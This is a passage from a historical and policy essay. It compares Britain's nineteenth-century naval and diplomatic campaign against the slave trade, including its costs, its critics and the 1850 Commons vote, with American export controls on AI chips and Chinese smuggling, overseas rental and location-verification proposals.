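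That is a reasonable account of the planters, but it also means fear alone did not stop them from buying slaves. Fear seems to have mattered more when Britain added to it. The Council of State worried that a conflict with Britain would cause revolts, and Graden himself thinks the British warships on the coast encouraged slaves to resist.

British force probably determined when Brazil acted, but whether the ban lasted depended on the strength of the Brazilian state. In the 1830s, when several provinces were in violent turmoil, the government could probably not have enforced a ban even if it had wanted to. Needell doubts that the rival Liberal party could have enforced one even in 1850, and thinks that a British attack on a Liberal government would have led to resistance and political chaos. The same pressure might well have failed a few years earlier or against a different cabinet. It might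 also have failed if Brazil had held out longer, because British support for the campaign was weakening.

### Why the shore mattered more than the sea

To stop a slave ship at sea, a cruiser had to find it and have a legal reason to board it. A slaver's captain could avoid capture by sailing at the right time or flying the right flag, but he eventually had to land several hundred people near buyers before food and water ran out. The *Mary E. Smith*, illegally fitted out in Boston, sailed in 1855, but its crew found nowhere in Brazil to land its 400 captives. Supplies were running low when a Brazilian warship caught it.

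The slave trade had never been hard for the Brazilian police to find. In mid-1850 Salvador's city council complained that everyone in town could recognise the slave ships at anchor and knew which houses held newly landed Africans for sale. A government also needs no treaty to police its own beaches, and it can imprison the people it catches, whereas the mixed courts could only confiscate ships.

Police on land had several chances to catch the same group of captives: when the ship landed them, while dealers held them in a depot, and when buyers came for them. These repeated checks raised the overall risk of discovery. If each stage carried a 40 per cent chance of discovery, a figure invented for illustration, only about 22 per cent of groups would get through all three. At sea, roughly four ships in five got through, so a trader could break even if the profit on a successful voyage was only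 a quarter of the loss on a failed one. If he lost 78 per cent of his voyages, that profit would have to be more than three and a half times the loss.

Those chances are useless if the police have been bribed. The government had the same beaches to watch under the law of 1831, but traders bribed governors, judges, juries and customs officials. By 1850 the government was stronger and had found a way to make the ban easier for planters to accept. Many planters were deep in debt to the slave traders, who were often Portuguese. Paulino told the deputies that these traders made most of the profit, and planters could still buy slaves within Brazil. The government asked its supporters to give up new imports but let them keep the people they already held, and slavery remained legal until 1888.

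### Gallinas and the lawsuit against Denman

Joseph Denman, the officer who had taken the *Maria da Gloria* back across the Atlantic, tried to stop the trade at the African end. In 1840 he was blockading Gallinas, a slaving centre in the south of what is now Sierra Leone, when the governor of the Sierra Leone colony asked him to rescue a free British subject and her infant from kidnappers there. Denman landed, freed them and persuaded the local chief to sign a treaty banning the trade. The chief's men then helped him burn the Spanish slave traders' storehouses. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* reports that the whole operation captured fifteen ships, freed 800 captives and destroyed eight barracoons (the buildings where traders held captives).

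The British government was delighted at first. The Admiralty promoted Denman, Parliament gave him and his men £4,000, and Palmerston encouraged other captains to do the same, which two did. The slave trade in that region dropped steeply, and traders as far away as Cuba were worried.

Then Aberdeen took over the Foreign Office. In May 1842 the government's law officers withdrew their support for such raids, and Aberdeen circulated a letter calling them illegal. He told the Admiralty that Britain had to use lawful means to end the slave trade, however desirable it was to end it. News of the letter spread quickly, and the traders resumed trading. New, less experienced officers on the coast preferred to patrol further out at sea, where they faced less legal risk but were also less likely to catch slave traders.

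One of the Spanish traders, Buron, sued Denman in England for £180,000. In *Buron v Denman* (1848) the court ruled for Denman because the government had approved the raid afterwards, which made it an act of state. A foreigner could not sue a British officer over such an act abroad. The ruling gave Denman much the same protection that Parliament had given naval officers in 1839, but it came almost eight years after the raid, and few captains would have wanted to face possible bankruptcy for that long.

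The government's lawyers now advised that raids on barracoons were lawful if a treaty with the local ruler authorised them. A parliamentary committee listed forty such treaties in 1848, and the navy began raiding again. Denman believed that a close blockade combined with attacks on the barracoons would have done far more than years of cruising offshore, but Commodore Charles Hotham was sceptical. The required consent was easier to get from African rulers than from European governments. Britain had spent years and a great deal of money getting the Europeans to agree to searches of their ships, while at Gallinas Denman got the chief's agreement after landing with an armed force.

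### Lagos and the charge of imperialism

Some abolitionists wanted to replace the slave trade with other business. In 1839 Buxton founded a society to promote treaties with African chiefs, trading posts and model farms, and the government agreed to send an expedition up the Niger. Fever struck the crew, and the expedition's model farm failed.

In 1851 Britain intervened at Lagos to install a ruler who would cooperate against the slave trade and encourage other commerce. The Church Missionary Society had been pressing for action because slavers were selling African Christians across the Atlantic. Britain had to intervene again in 1853, and in 1861, after a third intervention, it annexed the town.

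Brito (2023), in *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*, describes British policy as abolition enforced through "legal imperialism". Brito discusses Michel Erpelding, who argues that international law against slavery also helped to legitimise forced labour and exploitative relations between states. Many people at the time also suspected Britain's motives. *O Nacional* told its readers that Britain wanted what was left of Portugal's empire, and Palmerston's remark about Portuguese colonies suggests that this fear was not absurd. A former slave-ship doctor from Brazil told Parliament that some Brazilians thought Britain's aim was to hold back their country's growth.

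Britain did not seize any of those colonies over the slave trade, and its governments generally disliked the expense of new ones. It had been involved at Lagos for ten years before it annexed the town. An intervention could therefore end in colonial rule without anyone having planned it, though the evidence does not show that suppression was a cover for conquest. Once Britain had chosen a ruler for Lagos, it had to keep supporting him and his successors or let the trade return. Portugal and Brazil were weak, but they were recognised states with governments that could negotiate. Parliament repealed the Portuguese part of the 1839 Act after three years and the Aberdeen Act after twenty-four, whereas Lagos remained under British rule until Nigeria became independent in 1960.

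## What the campaign cost, and the vote to abandon it in 1850

In March 1850, six months before Brazil passed the law that ended its slave trade, the House of Commons voted on whether Britain should abandon its campaign. The navy had been patrolling off Africa under the search treaties for thirty-one years, and the trade was still close to its historical peak. Taxpayers were paying for the ships, the courts and the treaties, and merchants and shoppers had paid much more through less visible costs.

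### Nearly 2 per cent of national income

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. They call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. By comparison, they calculate that rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. But their estimate for the campaign adds together very different kinds of cost.

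| Cost to Britain, 1808–67 | Yearly average, share of national income | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Navy, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% | Government spending |
| Compensation to British slave owners | 0.09% | Government spending |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% | Lost revenue |
| The slave trade, and goods supplied to slave traders | 0.55% | Lost business |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% | Lost business |
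| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% | Lost business |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% | Lost business |
| Dearer sugar | 0.24% | Cost to consumers |

These rows add up to 1.95 per cent, but Kaufmann and Pape give a total of 1.78, which is the sum without exports to West Africa. They may have left that row out because it overlaps with the goods supplied to slave traders.

Only the first two rows are money the government spent, and together they make up about 8 per cent of the published total. The second is the £20 million that Parliament granted slave owners in 1833, when it freed the slaves in Britain's own colonies. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on an economics blog, the grant was about 5 per cent of a year's GDP, and the government borrowed so much to pay it that it did not repay the last of the debt until 2015. The grant did nothing directly to stop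 Spanish or Brazilian slavers. Enforcing the ban against other countries falls under the first row, which is less than 3 per cent of the total.

Most of the remaining cost came from Britain's own restraint while its rivals carried on. In the thirty-five years after 1807, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850. The planters had feared these losses when they asked the navy to stop other countries' trade.

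How much of this counts as a loss depends on what British ships, money and workers did instead. If a merchant gave up £10,000 a year from the slave trade and then earned £8,000 a year from cotton (both figures invented), the country lost £2,000 a year. The estimate also depends on how fast the British sugar islands would have grown with a continued supply of captives, which nobody can observe. The sugar row has another problem, because the high duties on foreign sugar protected British planters as well as free labour. The true total could be well below 1.8 per cent, although it was certainly much more than the government spent.

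The economic historian David Eltis made a comparison that needs fewer assumptions. *Britain, Slavery, and Anti-Slavery* (Biggar, 2021) reports his finding that the direct costs of suppression from 1816 to 1862 roughly equalled Britain's profits from the slave trade over an equally long period, from 1761 to 1807. This is hard to reconcile with the table, in which the lost slave trade is eleven times the cost of the navy, courts and diplomacy. The discrepancy is probably partly because Eltis counted only profits, whereas Kaufmann and Pape included the goods sold to slave traders and assumed that the business would have continued into the nineteenth century.

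### Ships, sailors and allies

The effort also grew over time, which the average of 0.05 per cent does not show. Kaufmann and Pape count fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835, about fifteen from then until 1843, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. William Hutt, the MP who led the campaign to withdraw them, put the cost in 1850 at £700,000 a year, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons*. That was as much as the cash Britain had promised Portugal and Spain for their treaties of 1815 and 1817. Hutt also said the country had spent £25 million on the policy in thirty years. That averages more than £800,000 a year, which is hard to believe unless he included other costs, because the squadron had been much smaller for most of the period.

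Hutt claimed that the campaign took up a quarter of the navy's ships at sea. Marginal Revolution gives a peak of just over 14 per cent of the fleet, and Biggar gives more than 13 per cent of the navy's manpower. Hutt counted about forty ships, but only twenty-six of them were on the West African coast. The others were off the Americas, where the navy had other work to do. Counting only the African ships lowers his figure to about 16 per cent, close to the modern estimates.

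Disease caused most of the 5,000 deaths. The dead included sailors, soldiers in the West African garrisons, and officials of the mixed court at Freetown. Kaufmann and Pape compare this to the United States losing about 55,000 people today.

They also count the damage to Britain's relations with other powers. The quarrel with France over searches helped end an alliance, and they argue that Britain then moved closer to Russia. This encouraged the tsar to expect British tolerance when he put pressure on the Ottoman Empire, which contributed to the Crimean War. This argument relies on a long chain of causes, and Britain and France fought the war on the same side. The risk of a clash with the United States was more immediate, and it limited what the navy could do around Cuba.

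In return, the navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 160,000 people, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. The Maritime Executive's *Enforcing the Rule of Law* estimates that traders carried off 3.2 million people from West Africa between 1808 and 1863. So the navy freed about one captive in twenty, although the navy and courts stopped about one ship in five. The rates differ partly because the navy caught many ships before they had taken captives aboard.

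### Why catching one ship in five was not enough

Suppose a slaving voyage costs C, a successful one earns R, and the navy catches a share p of the ships. The owner's average profit per voyage is (1 − p)R − C. This falls to zero when p = 1 − C/R, so the lower the cost relative to earnings, the larger the share of his ships he can lose without losing money overall.

The best price evidence from the debate is an 1839 letter to the Treasury from Lord John Russell, then colonial secretary. Russell wrote that an importer whose ship arrived safely received ten times what he had paid for his captives. If the captives had been his only expense, C/R would have been one-tenth, and the navy would have needed to catch 90 per cent of ships to make the trade unprofitable.

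An owner also had to pay for a ship, a crew, food and bribes. Suppose he spends 100 on captives and 500 on everything else, and sells the captives for 1,000. The tenfold price gap comes from Russell, but the other figures are invented. He breaks even if the navy catches 40 per cent of ships. If it catches one in five, he takes in an average of 800 on an outlay of 600, a profit of a third. His other expenses would have to reach 700, seven times the price of the captives, before a capture rate of one in five wiped out his profit.

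Russell wrote that the whole British navy would scarcely be enough to stop a trade this profitable. He was arguing for a new policy, the expedition up the Niger, so he had a reason to make the existing one look hopeless. But even if the true price gap was half as large, an owner with modest expenses could still have made money.

Captures also raise the price of captives. If traders compete until they only just cover their costs, captives will sell for C/(1 − p), where C is the cost of supplying them without captures and p is the share of ships captured. Capturing one ship in five therefore works like a 25 per cent tax on every shipload that lands, and capturing half would double the price. Whether planters then buy fewer people depends on how much they can earn from their labour, and a rise in the price of sugar can easily offset a 25 per cent tax.

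Insurance made the risk easier to bear. At a capture rate of one in five, an underwriter who covers the whole outlay of 600 needs a premium of at least 120. At that premium the owner's average profit is still 200, but he loses 120 instead of 600 if his ship is captured, so one capture need not ruin him. Russell wrote that traders insured their voyages "to a great extent". The higher premiums described to Parliament therefore burdened the trade, but traders could predict them and pass them on to planters.

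Prices suggest that the navy did not make captives scarce for long. Effective suppression should have raised prices in the Americas and lowered them in Africa, where dealers would have had fewer buyers. But African prices between 1830 and 1850 were generally close to those of 1783 to 1807, when the trade was at its height. In Brazil, according to Hutt, prices had been falling for six or seven years by 1850, even though Britain had opened its market to Brazilian sugar. One letter from the African coast reported more than 8,000 unsold captives in Brazil. But in Cuba, where officials on land were enforcing the law, prices rose sharply in the 1840s.

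### The witnesses against the squadron

By the late 1840s many MPs thought the policy had failed. According to Hansard, one of them told the Commons in March 1848 that Britain had spent its "blood and treasure" in vain and had increased the trade. Hutt chaired select committees on the subject in 1848 and 1849, and a majority of the first agreed with him. Two of that majority had left Parliament by the next session, so the second committee adopted its critical report only on Hutt's casting vote, which the government's supporters emphasized.

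The committees heard from fourteen naval officers. Captain Mansell, who had commanded the squadron, said no naval force could stop the trade while demand in the Americas was high. He had no doubt that if the navy closed some stretches of coast, the trade would "shift its quarters and break out elsewhere". His successor, Charles Hotham, had a well-disciplined force whose officers carried out his plans to his satisfaction, but he said he had neither stopped the trade nor permanently checked it, and that the trade's size depended entirely on demand. James Bandinel, who had run the Foreign Office's slave trade department for thirty years, thought the squadron had had no effect.

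Joseph Denman still believed that his plan for a close blockade and more raids like the one at Gallinas could end the trade in two years. Henry Matson was also hopeful. Hutt replied that neither man had served on the coast in the previous seven years, and that the traders had improved their methods since then. Both officers claimed credit for the steep fall in the trade in the early 1840s, but Hutt compared them to a parish sexton who thinks people come to church because he rings the bell so well, implying that the fall had other causes.

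His own explanation was that a commercial depression had reduced demand while Cuba and Brazil both happened to have officials who enforced the law. When those officials left and business recovered, the number of people exported from Africa rose from about 30,000 in 1842 to 84,000 in 1847, despite a stronger squadron. His explanation fits the Cuban evidence well, but it does not prove that the raids were useless, because Britain had disowned them in 1842, just before the trade recovered.

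Hutt also argued that no government had ever stopped a really profitable trade by force. Napoleon could not keep British goods out of Europe, and Britain could not keep out foreign silk even with officers all along its coast. An MP had once produced a banned silk handkerchief in the Commons, though a handkerchief is much easier to hide than several hundred enslaved people.

### Did the patrols make the voyages crueller?

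The most disturbing charge was that the navy had increased the suffering of the people it was trying to save. Traders packed captives into small, fast ships to escape the cruisers, and sometimes sailed in a hurry without enough food or water. They also ordered extra captives in Africa to make up for the ships they expected to lose. If more ships got through than expected, traders left some of the captives still held on the coast to starve.

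The equipment clause had an especially cruel effect. It let cruisers seize a ship for carrying too many water casks, so owners sent ships out with only enough casks for the crew and hoped to find more in Africa. Dr Cliffe, who knew the trade well, told the committee that captives died of thirst as a result. He said that when traders could carry all the water they needed, such deaths had happened only through carelessness.

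Cliffe owned slaves and had a strong motive to blame the navy, but two naval officers, Captain Chads and Commander Horton, also wrote that the policy added considerably to the horrors of the voyage. Chads thought Britain might largely succeed if every country made slave trading a serious crime and imprisoned the crews.

William Evans, the MP for North Derbyshire, disputed a claim that British interference caused the deaths of 25 per cent of the captives, pointing out that 14 per cent had died in the old legal trade from Bristol, even under regulation. This comparison does not address the point about water. Withdrawing the squadron might have made each voyage less deadly, but it would also have removed the roughly 25 per cent "tax" on landed captives, so traders might have carried more people. Neither side could measure which effect was larger.

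Evans also pointed out that a captain earned much less for seizing an empty slaver than for seizing one with captives aboard. That gave captains a reason to wait until the captives had been loaded.

### The vote of 19 March 1850

Hutt's motion asked the government to negotiate Britain's release from all its treaty obligations to station warships off Africa. He said the policy was futile, cruel and expensive, and risked war with France or the United States. Baillie, who seconded the motion, also attacked the Sugar Act of 1846. He compared Britain to a receiver of stolen goods who "kept a shop to keep up the appearance of respectability", because Manchester and Birmingham made the goods traded for captives in Africa and Britain now bought the sugar those captives produced.

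Baillie also said that Britain had missed a chance to win Cuban support for abolishing the slave trade. Before 1846, a leading merchant house in Cuba had asked Spain to abolish it, because access to the British sugar market would more than repay the loss. Britain then opened its market to slave-grown sugar without asking for anything in return. Baillie was speaking for one side, and one petition does not show that Spain would have agreed. But offering market access in exchange for abolition would have given Cuban planters a reason to support a ban, which the squadron could not give them.

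The campaign's defenders pointed partly to its results. Evans said the navy had seized 687 slavers in the nine years to 1848, compared with 166 in the nine years to 1839. By his figures, Cuban imports had fallen from 40,000 people in 1835 to 1,371 in 1844, and Brazilian imports from 94,000 in 1837 to 14,244 in 1844. The import figures end in 1844, the trade's low point, and he blamed the later rise in Brazil partly on the absence of British cruisers there in 1846. He also said Britain would need ten or twelve ships off Africa in any case to protect lawful merchants, so withdrawal would save less than Hutt claimed.

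Others appealed to national honour. Henry Labouchere told the House that the people of England would hold it to account if it agreed to the motion. According to a report of the debate reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, he quoted Hotham, the opposition's best witness, who had warned that withdrawal would bring "degradation to this country". Hotham thought the policy was futile but did not want Britain to be seen abandoning it.

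William Gladstone, the future prime minister, spoke for withdrawal. Russell, by now prime minister, made the vote a question of confidence in his government, so MPs who voted to bring the ships home risked bringing him down. The Commons rejected the motion by 232 votes to 154, and it would have passed if forty members had changed sides. The Spectator's *News of the Week* complained that the question of confidence had kept the House from deciding the motion on its merits, though the magazine clearly favoured withdrawal.

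Three months later the navy attacked slavers in Brazil's harbours. Hutt's motion covered only the ships off Africa, but it is hard to imagine a government attempting such an attack if Parliament had just voted to give up the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, but that figure includes the effect of pressure on Brazil and Cuba. Marginal Revolution calls the patrols themselves modestly successful at best.

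### Why Britain kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape explain Britain's persistence mainly through domestic politics. The most committed abolitionists were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. Many believed that God would punish England as a nation for tolerating slavery, and they linked slavery to the aristocratic and church privileges that disadvantaged them at home. They were willing to accept financial losses for their beliefs. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

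After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. Between 1835 and 1857 the gap between the two main parties in national elections was only 4 to 16 per cent of the vote, so neither could safely offend them. Politicians accepted the Dissenters' expensive moral programme, even though the Dissenters would not promise them support on anything else, because losing their votes could put a party out of power. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", as distinct from an ordinary logroll, in which two groups trade votes on each other's favourite issues.

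The theory fits the fall of the Whig government in 1841. The government wanted to cut the duties on foreign sugar, but abolitionists objected that this would encourage slavery, and the Conservative leader Robert Peel sided with them. Thirty-three Whig MPs abandoned the government. Parliament cut the duties anyway in 1846, by which time free traders had mobilised the public too. *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain* (2010) describes the dispute as one between opponents of slavery. Some thought free workers would outcompete slaves, while others thought slavery could be profitable and that its punishment would come outside the market. An MP could therefore vote for cheap sugar and still believe he opposed slavery.

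Other historians give more weight to the people in charge. McGregor, in a thesis on Palmerston, finds that public opinion had only limited influence on him. His motives included moral duty and real sympathy, but also Britain's economic and imperial interests. Some of the squadron's supporters were self-interested too. Baillie said some West Indian planters backed it because it raised the price of slaves for their foreign competitors, although Kaufmann and Pape think the planters had little political influence by then.

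*The long campaign*, by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, examines how MPs voted on ending the patrols. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason MPs supported the patrols. Votes are better evidence of MPs' motives than speeches, because voting to continue involved a sacrifice. But the 1850 vote is difficult to interpret because Russell had made it a test of loyalty to his government. The finding also does not rule out Kaufmann and Pape's account, since an MP who voted out of conviction could have won his seat with Dissenters' help.

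Kaufmann and Pape also suggest that acting alone may have made Britain more determined. Members of a coalition tend to ask whether they are doing more than their share, while a country acting alone can treat the effort as a matter of national pride. Labouchere's speech supports this, but Hutt cited Britain's isolation as a reason to stop, and 154 MPs voted with him.

A simpler explanation is that the squadron was cheap compared with the other costs of opposing slavery. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, the duties that kept out slave-grown sugar cost British consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, at least seven times what Hutt said the squadron cost in 1850. Parliament voted to end those duties in 1846, but four years later it voted to keep the squadron.

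## American chip export controls and the ways around them

No government today pursues foreign AI developers the way Britain pursued foreign slavers. The closest current example is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, which began in October 2022. China never agreed to it, and Chinese companies have got around it by smuggling chips, renting chips located abroad, making their own, and training their models on the outputs of American models.

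The controls leave American companies free to build whatever AI they like. Their purpose, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is to limit Chinese companies' ability to get the compute they need for frontier models. In the press release for the latest rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the United States "the global leader" in the field and promises to promote American technology around the world. Keeping a rival a year behind can satisfy a government that wants to lead, but it would not be enough for a ban, which fails if anyone finishes the prohibited system.

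### Licences and thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Exporters need a licence from the bureau to send chips above a set performance level to China, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere else. For companies on the bureau's Entity List, the licence requirement covers much more than chips. Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, has been on the list since 2019.

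The performance threshold has caused trouble from the start. The 2022 version restricted only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, slowed the data exchange and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Gregory Allen, an export control specialist, told Congress that officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the year between passed $9 billion, a figure that includes its other products.

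The 2023 version of the controls relies mainly on "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, against a main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the limit, much as slave traders had worked around treaties that banned the trade only north of the equator. The H20 scores about 2,400 but has fast memory, and Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth before Washington required a licence for it in April 2025.

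Washington then loosened the controls. It lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and since January 2026 the bureau has reviewed exports of some stronger chips case by case if they ship directly from the United States. These chips must score under 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the Compute Law Blog. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer B200, which scores about 36,000, does not. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists conditions including a 25 per cent tariff, independent testing and a cap on shipments to China at half of those to American customers. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the bureau approved H200 sales to a firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

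American law also applies to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan falls under American export controls if its makers used certain American software, technology or equipment, as nearly all makers of advanced chips do. The United States can threaten to cut off a factory or distributor that depends on its technology, whereas Britain had to find foreign slave ships and claim a right to board them.

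The Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and decides licence applications itself, so a Chinese buyer has no equivalent of the mixed courts that judged captured slave ships. Prosecutors must still prove criminal cases in an American court, where the maximum sentence is 20 years. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of $374,474 (roughly the price of one AI server) and twice the value of the sale. Inspection is weaker, because American officials generally need a foreign government's cooperation to examine a data centre in its territory, and they often rely on Nvidia to check on its own customers.

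### Why a few companies matter so much

The controls are possible because only a few companies make AI chips and their main components. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and AMD, Google and Amazon are among the other large suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading designs. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply almost all the high-speed memory the chips need. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) identifies TSMC's method of packaging memory and processor together as the tightest bottleneck in AI hardware during 2026.

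The machines that make the chips come from even fewer places. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Under American pressure, Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted some of ASML's older machines that September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, from December 2024, extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made equipment but exempted both countries because they had their own controls. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press allies to align their limits on such machines with American ones.

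A lithography machine fills a room and needs regular service from its maker, so smuggling one would achieve little. Servers full of finished chips are much easier to move.

### Smuggling through third countries

A smuggler usually sets up or recruits a company outside China to order servers. The company tells the seller that it will use the servers in its own data centre, then sends them on with false paperwork. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same pattern in four American criminal cases since 2025. In one, prosecutors said the front company was a Florida firm called Janford Realtor, which had never sold any property.

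Most proven cases are small. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in 2025, and its plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. In the largest case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and others in March 2026 over the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, but says the buyer had no capacity to use so many servers. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the reported buyer, a Bangkok firm, would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity to run them, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred.

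The most detailed estimate of the total is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI computing. It counts in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's peak speed against the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but warns that it ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI estimated the same flow from both ends:

- From the export side, it added up known allegations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this for doubtful claims and for chips that may never have arrived, then raised it on the assumption that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade. The median was 530,000.
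- From the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by what each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000 chips), and added an allowance for buyers who avoided this market. The median was 700,000.

The figures in the bottom row below come from blending the two. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had made an earlier estimate for 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. Each cell gives a median with a 90 per cent range.

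| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Two cases, Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, also make up almost 90 per cent of the allegations that Epoch AI counted.

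The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to establish even basic facts. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited it at the American government's request and found about 86,000. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had none of Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips after checking more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If that denial is true, Epoch AI's list of allegations would shrink by about two-fifths.

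Evidence since April 2026 mostly suggests a larger trade. Grunewald cites two people who say that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through other companies. That is more chips than in all of Epoch AI's cases combined, although some may be counted in both. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

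Such records often disagree for innocent reasons, and they include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) calculates that the servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000. Only AI servers cost that much. The paper estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips now in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. At the power use Grunewald assumes for the Supermicro servers, that could be as many as two million H100-equivalents. This is above Epoch AI's range, but it covers most of an additional year.

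Nvidia has also changed its position. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Smuggled chips sell for about one and a half to two times the maker's price, so enforcement works like a tax of 50 to 100 per cent. That is more than the 25 per cent that capturing one slave ship in five would have added to the price of captives, but well-funded companies still pay it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's compute, which may be tolerable for a country trying to stay ahead. Much less smuggling would be tolerable under a ban, because 30,000 H100s can complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three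 months, and even the low estimate of smuggled chips is nearly ten times that number. The chips went to many different buyers, but a government determined to build a forbidden model could gather them.

### Chips that report where they are

One proposal for countering smuggling is to make each chip prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond the round trip takes.

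A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it, a range that includes the data centres of southern Malaysia. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A chip's owner can make it seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

Nvidia announced optional location-checking software in December 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key, and it cannot locate a chip that stays offline. The seller would at least know which chips had not responded and could start looking for them, perhaps within days, whereas prosecutors have often learned of a shipment months after it reached China. But the checks would not recover a smuggled chip or affect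 the hundreds of thousands already in China.

Tracking features in chips could drive away legal buyers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking features and "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied installing any.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could often use banned chips legally if the chips stayed outside China. Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and others. Grunewald explains that such rentals were generally lawful as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. He estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The rental market is large enough to make this possible. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about 9 million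 of the 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for anyone to rent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close this route. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to supply significant compute to a company with its headquarters or parent in China. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. By the arithmetic above, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run, so the limit is well below what frontier training requires.

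A developer might try to rent 700 chips in each of 40 places, but the rule counts chips together when their data centres are networked into a single system, as a large training run usually requires. Running a finished model is easier to split up. Nanos and colleagues expect Chinese companies to move training home and run their models abroad.

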